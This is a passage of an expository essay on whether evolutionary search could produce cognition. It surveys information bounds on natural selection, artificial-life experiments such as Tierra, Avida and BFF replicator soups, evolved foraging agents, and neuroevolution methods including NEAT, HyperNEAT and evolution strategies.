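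Nobody has mapped the interactions among the genes or program parts that produce cognition, so it isn't clear which of these cases cognition resembles. The hard landscape also depends on carefully chosen fitness values and one unlucky starting point, and a modest change to either might open a short path.

### Chaitin's three kinds of evolution

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin compared blind search, evolution and design in a single model. Each organism in the model is a computer program that outputs a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. The largest number that an N-bit program can output, written BB(N), grows faster than any computable function, so a cleverer program is always possible.

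A mutation in this model is itself a program. It reads the whole organism and writes a new one, and a mutation program of k bits has probability 2^−k. Chaitin asked how many mutations it takes to reach a fitness of BB(N):

| Method | Mutations tried | For N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, with no memory of earlier progress | about 2^N | 10^30 |
| Cumulative evolution, which keeps improvements | between N^2 and N^3 | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
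| Design, with the best mutations in the best order | about N | 100 |

*Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* quotes only Chaitin's exponential figure for exhaustive search, which makes evolution look hopeless. Chaitin's figure for cumulative evolution is much closer to his figure for design.

However, no computer could run the model. Comparing two organisms requires determining whether each program will ever finish, and Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case. Chaitin assumes an oracle that supplies the answers, and he counts mutations instead of the computing time needed to evaluate them. He also allows a single mutation to rewrite an entire organism by a simple rule, which is far more powerful than flipping a few bits. For his comparison to apply to cognition, short rewrites would have to keep producing better minds, and testing each mind would have to take almost no computing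 time.

### How much information selection can add

Another way to estimate the maximum speed of evolution is to count the bits of selection in each generation. If each parent has two offspring and half of all offspring survive, selection amounts to one yes-or-no choice per generation, or one bit. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with sixteen children, of whom two survive. That is one in eight, or three bits.

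The physicist David MacKay showed in 1999 that sex can raise this limit from about one bit per generation to on the order of the square root of G bits, where G is the number of genes. In his model, each gene has two states, fitness is the number of good genes, as in OneMax, and the fitter half of the offspring survives.

The square root comes from the variation among individuals. In a random population, the number of good genes has a standard deviation of half the square root of G. Keeping the better half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4 times the square root of G. Sex then reshuffles the genes and restores much of the variation, so the next round of selection can raise the average by almost as much. Without sex, the descendants of a few individuals take over, and new variation comes only from mutation.

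The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 billion bits. Baum's lower estimate was 80 million bits. These are the rough minimum numbers of generations needed to fill each:

| Rate of gain | 6 billion bits | 80 million bits |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per generation, without sex | 6 billion | 80 million |
| Square root of G, with sex | 77,000 | 9,000 |

*Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* quotes an estimate of 10^12 generations since life began, so even the slower rate leaves ample time. About 300,000 generations of 20 years have passed in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. Humans reproduce sexually, and at the faster rate selection could have specified the entire genome several times over in that period. At the slower rate of one bit per generation, selection could have added at most 300,000 bits, or less than 40 kilobytes, and the genetic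 changes behind human reasoning would have to be small compared with what apes already had.

Researchers have disagreed about which rate is realistic. Robert Worden earlier put the limit at a small fraction of a bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* supports the square-root rate for random mating and perfect selection, and suggests Worden may have made different assumptions. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argued for a strict limit on how much of the human genome could be meaningful, but its addendum reports that a simple simulation with sexual reproduction did not match the argument.

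In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general bound that covers many kinds of selection, mutation and recombination. The information gained per generation is at most the population size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies. They also found that selection accumulates and maintains information most efficiently when it acts weakly on many genes at once. MacKay's faster rate also requires many genes that contribute independently, so sex may help much less if the genes for cognition interact strongly.

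An information bound gives a minimum search time but doesn't guarantee success. For example, finding a single 100-bit target string when all other strings are equally fit requires 100 bits of information. At one bit per generation, the minimum is 100 generations, but the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm takes 2 × 10^30 evaluations.

The minimum is still useful for an artificial search. Suppose a mind needs 80 million bits of inherited design, and a program without recombination keeps only the best of a million candidates in each generation. Choosing one candidate out of a million provides about 20 bits, so the search needs at least 4 million successive generations. If all the candidates in a generation run in parallel and each test takes a minute, those generations take nearly eight years. If each candidate needs a twenty-year upbringing, they take 80 million years. Recombination could reduce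 the number of generations to thousands if the genes contribute independently, and a design that leaves most of its knowledge to learning might need far fewer than 80 million inherited bits.

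## Experiments with self-replicating programs and agents

Most theorems about search time describe a procedure that scores each candidate and copies the best ones. In nature, variants spread by surviving and reproducing, without any external scoring. Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software and other media, have built systems that work the same way. Some start with a hand-written replicator, and others with random symbols.

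### Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, argued that a fixed fitness function limits evolution, because creatures can't succeed in ways its designer never considered. He built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for processor time and memory. Copying errors cause mutations, and programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

Ray wrote an ancestor program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, and he hoped its descendants would diversify as animals did in the Cambrian explosion. He did not try to reproduce the origin of life. The ancestor measured its own length, claimed a block of memory for a daughter program, copied itself there and started again. According to Ray (1995), 48 of the 80 instructions performed no operation and only formed patterns that marked places in the code.

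Ray also designed the language to tolerate mutation. In ordinary machine code, nearly every random change breaks a program, partly because instructions contain exact numerical addresses. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. A jump instruction carries a short pattern, such as 0001, and the computer looks for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110. The nearest match might be in a neighbouring program. Programs can run each other's code but can't overwrite it.

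Interactions that Ray had not programmed soon evolved in his Tierra simulation, beginning with parasitism. A typical parasite had 45 instructions and no copying procedure, so it used a neighbour's. Parasites copied themselves quickly because they were short, but when they became common, many could not find a host. Some hosts then evolved immunity, and others became hyper-parasites, which took processor time from the parasites that tried to use them.

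However, the programs did not keep growing more complex. The University of Delaware's Messenger reports that the smallest replicator had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Much larger programs also appeared, including one with more than 23,000 instructions, but they quickly went extinct. Extra code took time to copy, and Tierra offered few ways for it to make up for that time. Programs could shrink only so far, since a self-sufficient program needs enough instructions to copy itself. Ray acknowledged that his results fell far short of the Cambrian explosion.

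### Avida and the value of simpler functions

Avida, a later system, rewards programs for doing more than replicating. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how a complex ability evolves. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program of 50 instructions. Fifteen instructions handled replication, and the other 35 did nothing. When this ancestor replicated, its offspring had an average of 0.225 new mutations.

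The programs could read strings of 32 bits and output a result. A program that correctly performed one of nine logic functions ran faster from then on, and so reproduced sooner. The language had only one logic instruction, *nand*, so a program had to use it several times to perform the harder functions.

| Function | Output is 1 where | Fewest *nand* operations | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
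| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs match | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions ran 2^25 (about 34 million) times as fast as a program of the same length that performed none.

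EQU, the hardest function, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Each run lasted 15,873 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. Lenski and colleagues measured how long EQU took to first appear in mutational steps, which count only the generations in which an offspring differed from its parent. It took between 51 and 721 steps. In the population they examined most closely, EQU appeared at step 111, after roughly 4,400 generations at the ancestor's rate.

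The first program to perform EQU in that population had 60 instructions, 35 of which were individually necessary for EQU. Most of the 35 had accumulated earlier, and 22 also contributed to simpler functions. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had disabled NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed that earlier mutation, EQU disappeared, so a search that accepted only improvements would have missed this route to EQU.

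They then ran 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None evolved it, although they tested an average of 21.5 million genotypes, compared with 12.2 million in the populations that were also rewarded for simpler functions. In another 360 populations, one or two of the simpler functions earned nothing, and 34 percent still evolved EQU. The populations needed rewards for some simpler functions, but no particular function or pair of functions was essential.

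The experimenters' rewards therefore determined which abilities were worth having. Lenski and colleagues chose nine functions that build on one another, checked the programs' answers automatically and set rewards that rose with difficulty. Selection found the code for these functions, sometimes by surprising routes. Once a program performed all nine, it could improve only by replicating more efficiently.

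Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, so providing them does not unfairly bias the experiment. This is a fair defence of Darwin's account of complex organs. But a search for human-level cognition needs a far longer series of useful stages, which either an experimenter or the simulated world has to provide.

### Replicators from random programs

Tierra and Avida both began with a program that could already copy itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, a study mostly by researchers at Google, removed that head start. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, written in a language called BFF. It has ten instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and form loops. Most byte values do nothing. The programs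 interact as follows:

1. The computer picks two programs at random and joins them into one 128-byte tape.
2. It runs the tape from the first byte, reading at most 8,192 characters. Instructions and data share the tape, so the code can overwrite either program.
3. It cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the soup.

If a program happens to copy itself over its partner, the soup then contains two copies of it. There is no fitness function, and programs are copied only by the instructions of programs in the soup.

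Replicators took over the soup in 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs (rounds of interaction). In one run that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced byte by byte, the first replicator appeared at epoch 2,355. Takeovers were about as common without background mutation.

Few replicators were present from the beginning. Replicators took over in only three of 1,000 runs of 128 epochs, whereas a planted hand-written replicator took over in 22 percent of runs of that length. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another, not through random sampling or mutation.

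A follow-up from the same Google team revises that conclusion. The earlier study could detect replicators only once they had spread widely. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test for individual programs. It runs a program beside random bytes, then runs the resulting copy beside fresh random bytes, and so on for five rounds. The program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of the 64 bytes reliably end up in the right places. They then compared how many programs each method goes through before it finds a replicator.

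| Method | Average number of programs tested |
|---|---|
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs that interact in a soup | 5 million |
| Random programs, with bytes in the proportions that a soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random programs, with half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program's length apart, which makes exact copying easier. With that change, random sampling needs about one fiftieth as many tests as interaction. Knierim and colleagues report a 25-fold advantage, which matches counting the soup's 2.5 million interactions instead of the 5 million programs in them. Sampling whole programs changes far more bytes at a time than interaction, but the best mixture still did better when they mutated only one byte in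 200 per round.

Interaction is therefore necessary for replicators to spread, but it isn't an unusually powerful way to find them. The fastest samplers relied on Knierim and colleagues' knowledge of which bytes were useful. Without that knowledge, random sampling did worse than interaction by a factor of about six.

They also blocked interactions that joined copied fragments into increasingly complex combinations. Replicators still appeared but no longer took over. Unlike EQU in Avida, the first replicators in BFF did not have to be assembled in stages from simpler parts.

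### How much the language matters

This first step took very little computation. If every program takes part in one interaction per epoch, 16,000 epochs involve about 10^9 interactions and at most 10^13 steps. The K computer could do a thousand times as many operations in a second. Copying can arise quickly in a suitable language, although reliable copying is one of the slow early steps in the recapitulation argument.

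Other languages gave different results. In a version of Forth, a language that keeps its working data in a stack, a single byte can copy itself into the neighbouring program. Replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in nearly all runs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no replicators after billions of executions. The shortest replicator they could write by hand was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language.

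There are about 10^60 possible strings of 25 bytes. Many of them may replicate, which would make the odds of finding a replicator better than one in 10^60, but these runs found none. By contrast, about one in 29 million random BFF programs replicates, roughly the chance of guessing three bytes correctly. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that the length of the shortest replicator matters, though it is probably not the only factor.

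Random search had produced replicators before. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, found them among random Lisp programs. In all these systems, the designer supplies a language and a machine that runs it. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the interpreter in the BFF experiments stays fixed. Early life had to evolve its own machinery for reading genes, so the small amount of computation needed to produce replicators in software is weak evidence of how hard that was.

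### After replication

Replicators continued to change after they appeared. In the BFF run that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced, zeros filled the soup and disrupted the first replicators, and a new family took over. The same group also simulated the Z80, a real microprocessor, with programs on a grid. Replicators that used the processor's stack spread first and formed an ecosystem of several kinds. More robust replicators that used the Z80's block-copy instructions then replaced them.

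These later replicators were better at copying themselves but did nothing else. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues tested whether random programs could evolve replication and problem-solving together. They placed 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each on 32 grids and assigned each grid a polynomial for its programs to calculate. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so harder polynomials require loops.

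A program that gave the right answer for three random inputs was always selected for an interaction, unless it was penalized for slowness. A program that failed had a 30 percent chance of being selected. The computer still did not copy programs itself, so a correct program that could not replicate would soon be replaced by one that could.

Over a million epochs, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and calculate some linear, quadratic and cubic polynomials. The first replicators to spread were long chains of instructions that filled all 32 bytes, and the number of solved tasks fell as they took over. Later replicators used the block-copy instruction, LDIR, which needs only a few bytes and leaves room for a calculation. When Cicala and colleagues removed LDIR and closely related instructions, replicators with a hand-over-hand copying loop evolved instead. These replicators consistently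 took over when there were tasks to solve, but without tasks they still had not fully taken over after ten million epochs.

Isolated populations given one complex polynomial consistently failed to solve it, even when they were rewarded for partial improvements. Populations reliably solved such tasks only when several of them, each with a different task, occasionally exchanged programs, so that solutions to easy polynomials could become starting points for harder ones. This matches Avida's result, but in a system where replication itself had to evolve. The researchers still chose the 32 tasks.

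### Agents in grid worlds

Walking, foraging and hunting are closer to animal cognition than computing polynomials is. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated large populations of agents that had to find food and water. The study came mostly from Harvard, and John (2026) described it for the university's Kempner Institute in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*

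Each agent has a neural network with 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers, which start out random. It can move, rest, eat, reproduce and, in some runs, attack. Moving and other actions use energy and water. An agent that has gathered enough resources can create a child, whose network is a copy of the parent's with small random changes. Nothing rewards the agents for any behaviour, and they don't learn during their lives.

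In one set of experiments, agents lived on a beach with water on one side and land on the other. Agents that wandered inland often died there because they couldn't find their way back to the water. Their bodies left a growing stock of biomass, the material that agents need to reproduce. Any agent that could walk inland, eat and return to the water would have plenty of food. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining, and recorded it when the biomass on land fell by at least 10 percent from its peak.

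The experiments varied the size of the world and whether agents had a compass, with four runs for each combination. Each run lasted two million time steps unless every agent died first.

| World size and starting population | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024, 32,768 agents | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
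| 512 × 512, 8,192 agents | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256, 2,048 agents | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128, 512 agents | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64, 128 agents | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Four runs were a small sample, so Bejjani and colleagues ran another 192 at two of the world sizes. At any given time, populations in the 512 × 512 worlds went extinct at about 4 percent of the rate in the 128 × 128 worlds and began mining at six times the rate. The compass had a larger effect, raising the rate at which populations began mining about 35-fold.

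Larger worlds mainly made success more reliable. In the first set of runs with a compass, mining began after an average of 40,000 to 85,000 steps wherever it evolved, with no clear trend by size. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, told John that a larger population is less likely to die out from an early accident and has more time to recover.

In another set of experiments, some agents in an ocean world could see a 7 × 7 patch of their surroundings. They spent less time moving and more time eating than blind agents, and their attacks killed another agent about 75 percent of the time. In the largest world, populations with vision averaged 63,000 agents and blind populations averaged 23,000. In the 128 × 128 world, the averages were 1,092 and 848, so vision gave a much smaller advantage there.

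This is good evidence that foraging and predation can evolve without a designer who rewards them. However, Bejjani and colleagues built in reproduction, the sensors, the list of actions and the layout of the network. That layout has no memory, and more generations would not add one, so an agent can follow a rule such as "walk west when thirsty" but can't remember where it last found water.

### Measuring open-endedness

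Open-endedness is a system's capacity to keep producing new and more complex forms indefinitely. Ray used the term more loosely, for evolution that produces structures the system's creator did not design or foresee. Tierra's parasites met his definition, but their appearance alone does not meet the stricter one.

Researchers have no single measure of this. In Avida they can count logic functions, and Cicala and colleagues counted solved polynomials. These counts are clear, but they can't exceed the number of tasks on the list, and they miss any ability nobody thought to test.

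Measures based on compression don't need a list. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues introduced one that they call high-order entropy. For a string of n bytes, it is

H − K/n

where H is the entropy per byte, calculated from how often each byte value occurs, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the string. No algorithm can calculate K in general, so they used the size of a compressed file instead.

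For random bytes, H is about 8 bits and the compressed size is also about 8 bits per byte, so the measure is about 0. If one program has filled the soup with its copies, the soup compresses to almost nothing and the measure is close to H. A jump in the measure is therefore a good sign that replicators have taken over.

It is a poor measure of what happens afterwards, because it can never exceed 8 bits, however long evolution continues. A soup full of one simple replicator can also score higher than a soup of many different, more capable programs, because variety makes the file harder to compress. Hannun describes the general difficulty as finding a measure that separates interesting behaviour from both trivial repetition and pure randomness.

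Another approach is to count the new genes or behaviours that persist and compare the count with a control run in which survival is random. If they persist more often than in the control, selection is probably keeping them. But useful new genes or behaviours can keep appearing without becoming more complex, so this test also needs a measure of what the organisms can do.

None of these experiments showed complexity continuing to grow. Tierra's replicators became shorter, and Avida's populations could at most complete a list of nine functions. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran Forth programs on one long tape, where the replicators kept changing but stayed broadly similar. In the beach run that Bejjani and colleagues describe in most detail, agents had cleared the land of biomass by step 200,000, and the population was largely stable for the remaining 1.8 million steps.

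### Too little computation, or a missing ingredient

One explanation for this levelling off is that the experiments were far too small. Running a network with 22,000 parameters once takes about 44,000 FLOP. In the largest ocean runs, 63,000 agents acted for 1.7 million steps, so their networks used about 5 × 10^15 FLOP in total. By Cotra's estimate, ancestral worms would together have done that much computation in half a billionth of a second.

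The results with different world sizes offer some support for this explanation. Populations without a compass went extinct in every world except the largest, where all four survived and one evolved mining, so a larger world partly made up for the missing sense. Walsman hopes that still larger simulations will produce behaviour like that of octopuses or birds, and his team is working to run them across many processors. He doesn't know whether such behaviour needs a huge world or could evolve in a small, well-designed one.

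The other explanation is that these systems lack something that evolution on Earth had. Two of the experiments support it directly. Avida populations that were rewarded only for EQU tested nearly twice as many genotypes as the others and still failed to evolve it. In the study by Cicala and colleagues, solving the harder polynomials depended on exchange between populations with different tasks. In both cases, changing the stages available to selection helped.

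Researchers have suggested several other ingredients:

- **Room to grow.** A BFF program has 64 bytes, or 512 bits, a tiny fraction of Baum's estimate for human DNA. More computing time can't fit a complex design into one such program, although groups of programs might share the work.
- **Better recombination.** Knierim and colleagues think biology gains a great deal from mixing genes between organisms. They don't consider interaction in BFF an effective model of this, and they call finding a good one an open problem.
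- **An encoding that evolves.** Hannun's meta-evolutionary algorithms would allow this.
- **A world that keeps getting harder.** Hannun also notes that learning systems usually settle down if the data and the range of possible designs stay fixed. Systems that generate their own training tasks are one attempt to avoid this.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. Researchers would first run the same system with ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much computation, and record how many new abilities appear and how complex they are. If progress stops at a higher level each time, computation was at least part of the limit. If it stops at the same level, they would hold computation constant and add one ingredient, such as longer genomes or exchange between populations. If progress then reached a higher level, the added ingredient mattered.

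A flat result could still mislead, because a search that takes exponentially long looks the same as one that has stopped. The test also needs a measure without a built-in ceiling. Bejjani and colleagues' beach worlds cover a 256-fold range in area, enough to show that larger worlds help populations survive and evolve mining. But those comparisons track a few chosen behaviours, so they can't show whether larger worlds would keep producing new behaviours.

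## Experiments on the starting structure and encoding of neural networks

Neural networks are well suited to experiments that change one ingredient at a time. A network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. The units between the inputs and outputs are called hidden units. Neuroevolution uses evolutionary search to set the weights or structure of these networks. Many of its test tasks have a clear end point, so researchers can count how many evaluations each version of a search needs. In one well-known comparison, the version with the least starting structure was the fastest.

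### Growing a network from no hidden units

In early neuroevolution, an engineer usually chose the layout of the network and the search adjusted only the weights. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, evolved both with a method called NEAT. Its encoding is direct: the genotype lists every connection, with the two units it joins and its weight. The method works as follows:

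1. The first networks have no hidden units. Every input connects straight to every output, with random weights.
2. Mutation usually changes weights. Occasionally it adds a connection between two units, or inserts a new unit into an existing connection. The connection into the new unit gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it keeps the old weight, so the network behaves almost as it did before.
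3. Each new connection gets a serial number, or historical marking, which its descendants inherit. When two networks mate, the program lines up the connections with matching numbers and takes each one from either parent at random. Connections that only one parent has come from the fitter parent.
4. The program sorts similar networks into species, and networks compete mainly within their own species.

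The historical markings prevent a common failure of crossover. Two networks can perform the same calculation with their hidden units in a different order. If one lists its units as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A, their offspring may get C, B, C and lose A. Ten hidden units have about 3.6 million possible orders. The markings are serial numbers, and connections with the same number descend from the same ancestor, so the program can match them without working out what each part does.

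Species give new structure time to become useful. A new unit often lowers fitness until selection has tuned its weights, and in open competition it would usually die out first. NEAT measures the distance between two networks as

δ = U/N + c × W

where U is the number of connections that only one of them has, N is the length of the longer genotype (or 1 if both are short), and W is the average difference between the weights they share. In most of the experiments c was 0.4, and networks more than 3 apart usually ended up in different species. Each species then gets offspring in proportion to its average fitness. A new species of five networks therefore gets as many offspring as an old one of fifty with the same average.

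### Which parts of NEAT mattered

Stanley and Miikkulainen removed one part of NEAT at a time and tested each version on double pole balancing. In this task, a cart on a short track carries two hinged poles, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres. The network receives the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of each pole, and pushes the cart left or right. Fitness is the number of time steps both poles stay up. A network succeeds if it keeps them up for 100,000 steps, about half an hour of simulated time.

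Each population had 150 networks, and a run failed if it found no solution within 1,000 generations. The published averages leave out failed runs, which makes the weaker versions look better than they were. The last column below corrects for this by adding 150,000 evaluations for every failure.

| Version | Evaluations in successful runs | Failed runs | Evaluations per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
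| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% | 3,600 |
| No mating | 5,557 | 0% | 5,557 |
| Random starting layouts with 1 to 10 hidden units | 23,033 | 5% | 31,000 |
| Random starting layouts and no species | 25,600 | 25% | 76,000 |
| Fixed layout with 10 hidden units | 30,239 | 80% | 630,000 |

The minimal start was faster because it left fewer weights to search. A network with six inputs connected directly to one output has six weights, while one with a layer of ten hidden units between them has 70. NEAT adds weights only when a mutation creates new structure, and selection discards the additions that don't help. A population that starts with random layouts has to tune many connections that selection has not yet tested.

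The figures in the last three rows are rough, since each rests on only 20 runs. The fixed-layout result is also better evidence about NEAT without growth than about fixed layouts in general. An earlier method called ESP, which evolves a separate population for each hidden unit of a fixed layout, solved the same task in 3,800 evaluations. On a harder version, in which the network no longer received the velocities, NEAT took 33,184 evaluations and ESP took 169,466. Most of that difference came from ESP getting stuck and restarting about four times per solution. Stanley and Miikkulainen found that the two methods otherwise worked at similar rates.

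The advantage of a minimal start may not extend to cognition. Pole balancing has very small solutions: NEAT's successful networks had between zero and four hidden units, so in some runs the starting layout was already sufficient and evolution only had to adjust the weights. The engineers had also chosen sensors that measured exactly the quantities a controller needs. If a task's simplest solution has millions of hidden units, starting with no hidden units would keep the early search small but leave millions to add.

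NEAT adds that structure slowly. In most of these experiments, an offspring had a 3 percent chance of gaining a new unit. At that rate, a lineage would need about 3 × 10^12 generations to accumulate 10^11 units, roughly the number of neurons in a human brain, even if every addition survived. That is more generations than in the whole history of life, which one estimate puts at 10^12, so a search for a brain-sized network has to add structure in larger pieces.

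### Encodings that reuse instructions

About 25,000 genes can specify a human body of trillions of cells because development uses the same genes in many places. Indirect encodings imitate this reuse. A common one is the compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and calculates what belongs there. To draw a picture, a program gives the CPPN each pixel's coordinates and paints that pixel the colour it returns.

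The units of a CPPN compute functions that produce regular patterns. A Gaussian, or bell curve, has the same value at x = −2 as at x = 2, so anything that depends on x only through a Gaussian is symmetrical. A sine wave repeats, and a sine wave passed through a Gaussian gives a row of symmetrical motifs. A single mutation can then alter every copy of a motif, whereas a direct encoding would need a separate mutation for each copy.

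HyperNEAT uses CPPNs to build larger neural networks. An engineer arranges the units of the large network on grids. For every possible connection, the CPPN receives the coordinates of both ends and outputs a weight. Two grids of 100 by 100 units have 10^8 possible connections between them. A direct encoding would list a weight for each one, but a CPPN with a few dozen connections can compute them all. NEAT evolves the CPPN, so the genotype still starts small and grows.

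*On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) compared HyperNEAT with a direct encoding on problems with adjustable regularity. Both used the same mating and species rules and networks with the same number of units. The only difference was that the direct encoding evolved each weight separately.

The simplest problem was to reproduce a list of target weights. If P_i is the i-th weight of the evolved network and T_i is its target, both between −3 and 3, fitness depends on the sum

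Σ over i of (6 − |P_i − T_i|)

Each weight contributes independently to fitness, like each bit in OneMax, so a direct encoding can improve one weight at a time whatever the targets are. How hard the problem is for HyperNEAT depends on the targets. A CPPN that outputs a constant solves the problem if the targets are all equal, but if they are unrelated, the CPPN must become a complicated function that passes through every target. The other two problems were harder. One had interacting parts, and in the other the network controlled a simulated four-legged robot.

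On all three problems, HyperNEAT performed worse as the problem became less regular, and its advantage over the direct encoding shrank. These results directly measure the encoding's representational bias. It made regular networks easy to reach and irregular ones hard, which improved the search when the solution was regular but not in general.

Clune and colleagues then combined the two encodings in a hybrid, in which a CPPN produces a regular pattern and a direct encoding adjusts individual weights. The hybrid matched HyperNEAT on regular problems and did better on problems with some irregularity. They suggest that learning during an animal's lifetime may make similar adjustments.

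HyperNEAT starts with spatial information that embryos have to create. Embryos use chemical gradients to give cells information about their position in the body, whereas HyperNEAT receives exact coordinates, and the engineer decides which units are neighbours. In checkers, for example, an engineer can arrange the inputs like the squares on the board, which makes it easy to treat nearby squares differently from distant ones. A search from a minimal start would have to evolve an equivalent of this spatial layout.

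Biological development also adapts to its own mistakes and changes. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes how a limb forms. Bone and skin precursors come first, and the other tissues arrange themselves around them in response to signals, so a mutation that changes the skeleton does not need matching mutations in the other tissues. CPPNs cannot adapt this way because they compute each part from its position alone. Erden and Faltings argue that most genetic algorithms neglect this source of useful variation, but they do not measure how much it would speed up a search.

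Engineers can also build knowledge of a problem into the first generation and the mutations. *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, 2019) describes a factory that must schedule the casting of metal parts. The largest version of the problem had a billion variables, about a million times as many as most search methods can handle. An evolutionary search found near-optimal schedules because its designers fitted the starting population and the variation operators to the structure of the problem. Nobody understands the structure of cognition well enough to design a search for it in this way.

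### Goals that change but share parts

A changing task can produce reusable parts even with a direct encoding. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed this in 2005 by evolving logic circuits made of NAND gates. They switched the goal at regular intervals between computing (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W) and computing (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W).

Under these alternating goals, the circuits evolved a separate part for each XOR. When the goal switched, they only had to change where the two parts met, so the population adapted quickly. Circuits that evolved towards one fixed goal were usually not modular. Their tangled connections worked just as well as long as the goal stayed the same.

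In 2007, Kashtan, Elad Noor and Alon found that evolution also reached a goal faster when the goal alternated with related ones than when it stayed fixed. The speed-up was greater for goals that were harder to reach when fixed. One reason is that a population stuck on a local peak under one goal may be on a slope under another.

If the speed-up keeps growing with difficulty, it would help the hardest searches most. But these circuits were tiny, and the experimenters designed the goals to share parts, much as Lenski and colleagues chose functions for Avida that build on one another. Natural environments also pose many related problems, for example fleeing predators and chasing prey both require judging distance, but no one has measured how much of the speed-up carries over to them.

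### Learning from one score

The networks described so far were small. The main obstacle to evolving large networks is that each test gives only one number for the whole network, which is not enough to tell which of its million weights to change.

Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1960s and 1970s, make good use of such scores. Each generation has three steps:

1. The program makes N copies of a central network and adds a small random number to every weight in each copy.
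2. It tests each copy and records its score.
3. It averages the random changes, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and moves the central network in that direction.

If v_i is the list of random numbers for copy i, σ is the size of the mutations and f_i is the copy's score, the direction is

(1/(Nσ)) × Σ over i of f_i × v_i

On average, this points in the direction that improves the expected score of the mutated copies. When the mutations are small, that direction is nearly the gradient. The fitness function does not need to be smooth, because the program never differentiates it.

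A simple case shows what the missing information costs. Suppose the score changes linearly near the central network, with gradient g, and the program subtracts the central network's own score from every f_i. For a network with d weights, the expected squared error of the estimated direction is then

|g|^2 × (d + 1)/N

With a million weights and 1,000 copies, the error is about 32 times as long as the gradient. Reducing it to the length of the gradient takes about a million copies. Backpropagation, the procedure behind gradient descent, works backwards through the network to calculate all million slopes, and takes only a few times as much computation as one test.

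If the population has to grow in proportion to the number of weights, the computation per generation grows roughly with the square of that number. A network a thousand times larger needs a thousand times as many tests, and each test takes about a thousand times as much computation, so one generation takes about a million times as much. One step of gradient descent takes only about a thousand times as much. The assumption about population size is pessimistic, because errors do little harm in directions that hardly affect the score. This may help explain why researchers can tune already-trained language models using only a hundred or so variants per step.

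Interest in training large networks this way revived in 2017. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train networks for simulated walking and Atari games, with as many as 1,440 copies per generation. Their machines needed to exchange only scores, because each could recreate the others' random changes from a shared seed. Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues at Uber then used a simple genetic algorithm to evolve networks with more than four million weights to play Atari games. Games suit these methods better than many other tasks, because when a score arrives only after hundreds of actions, the gradient is noisy for other methods too.

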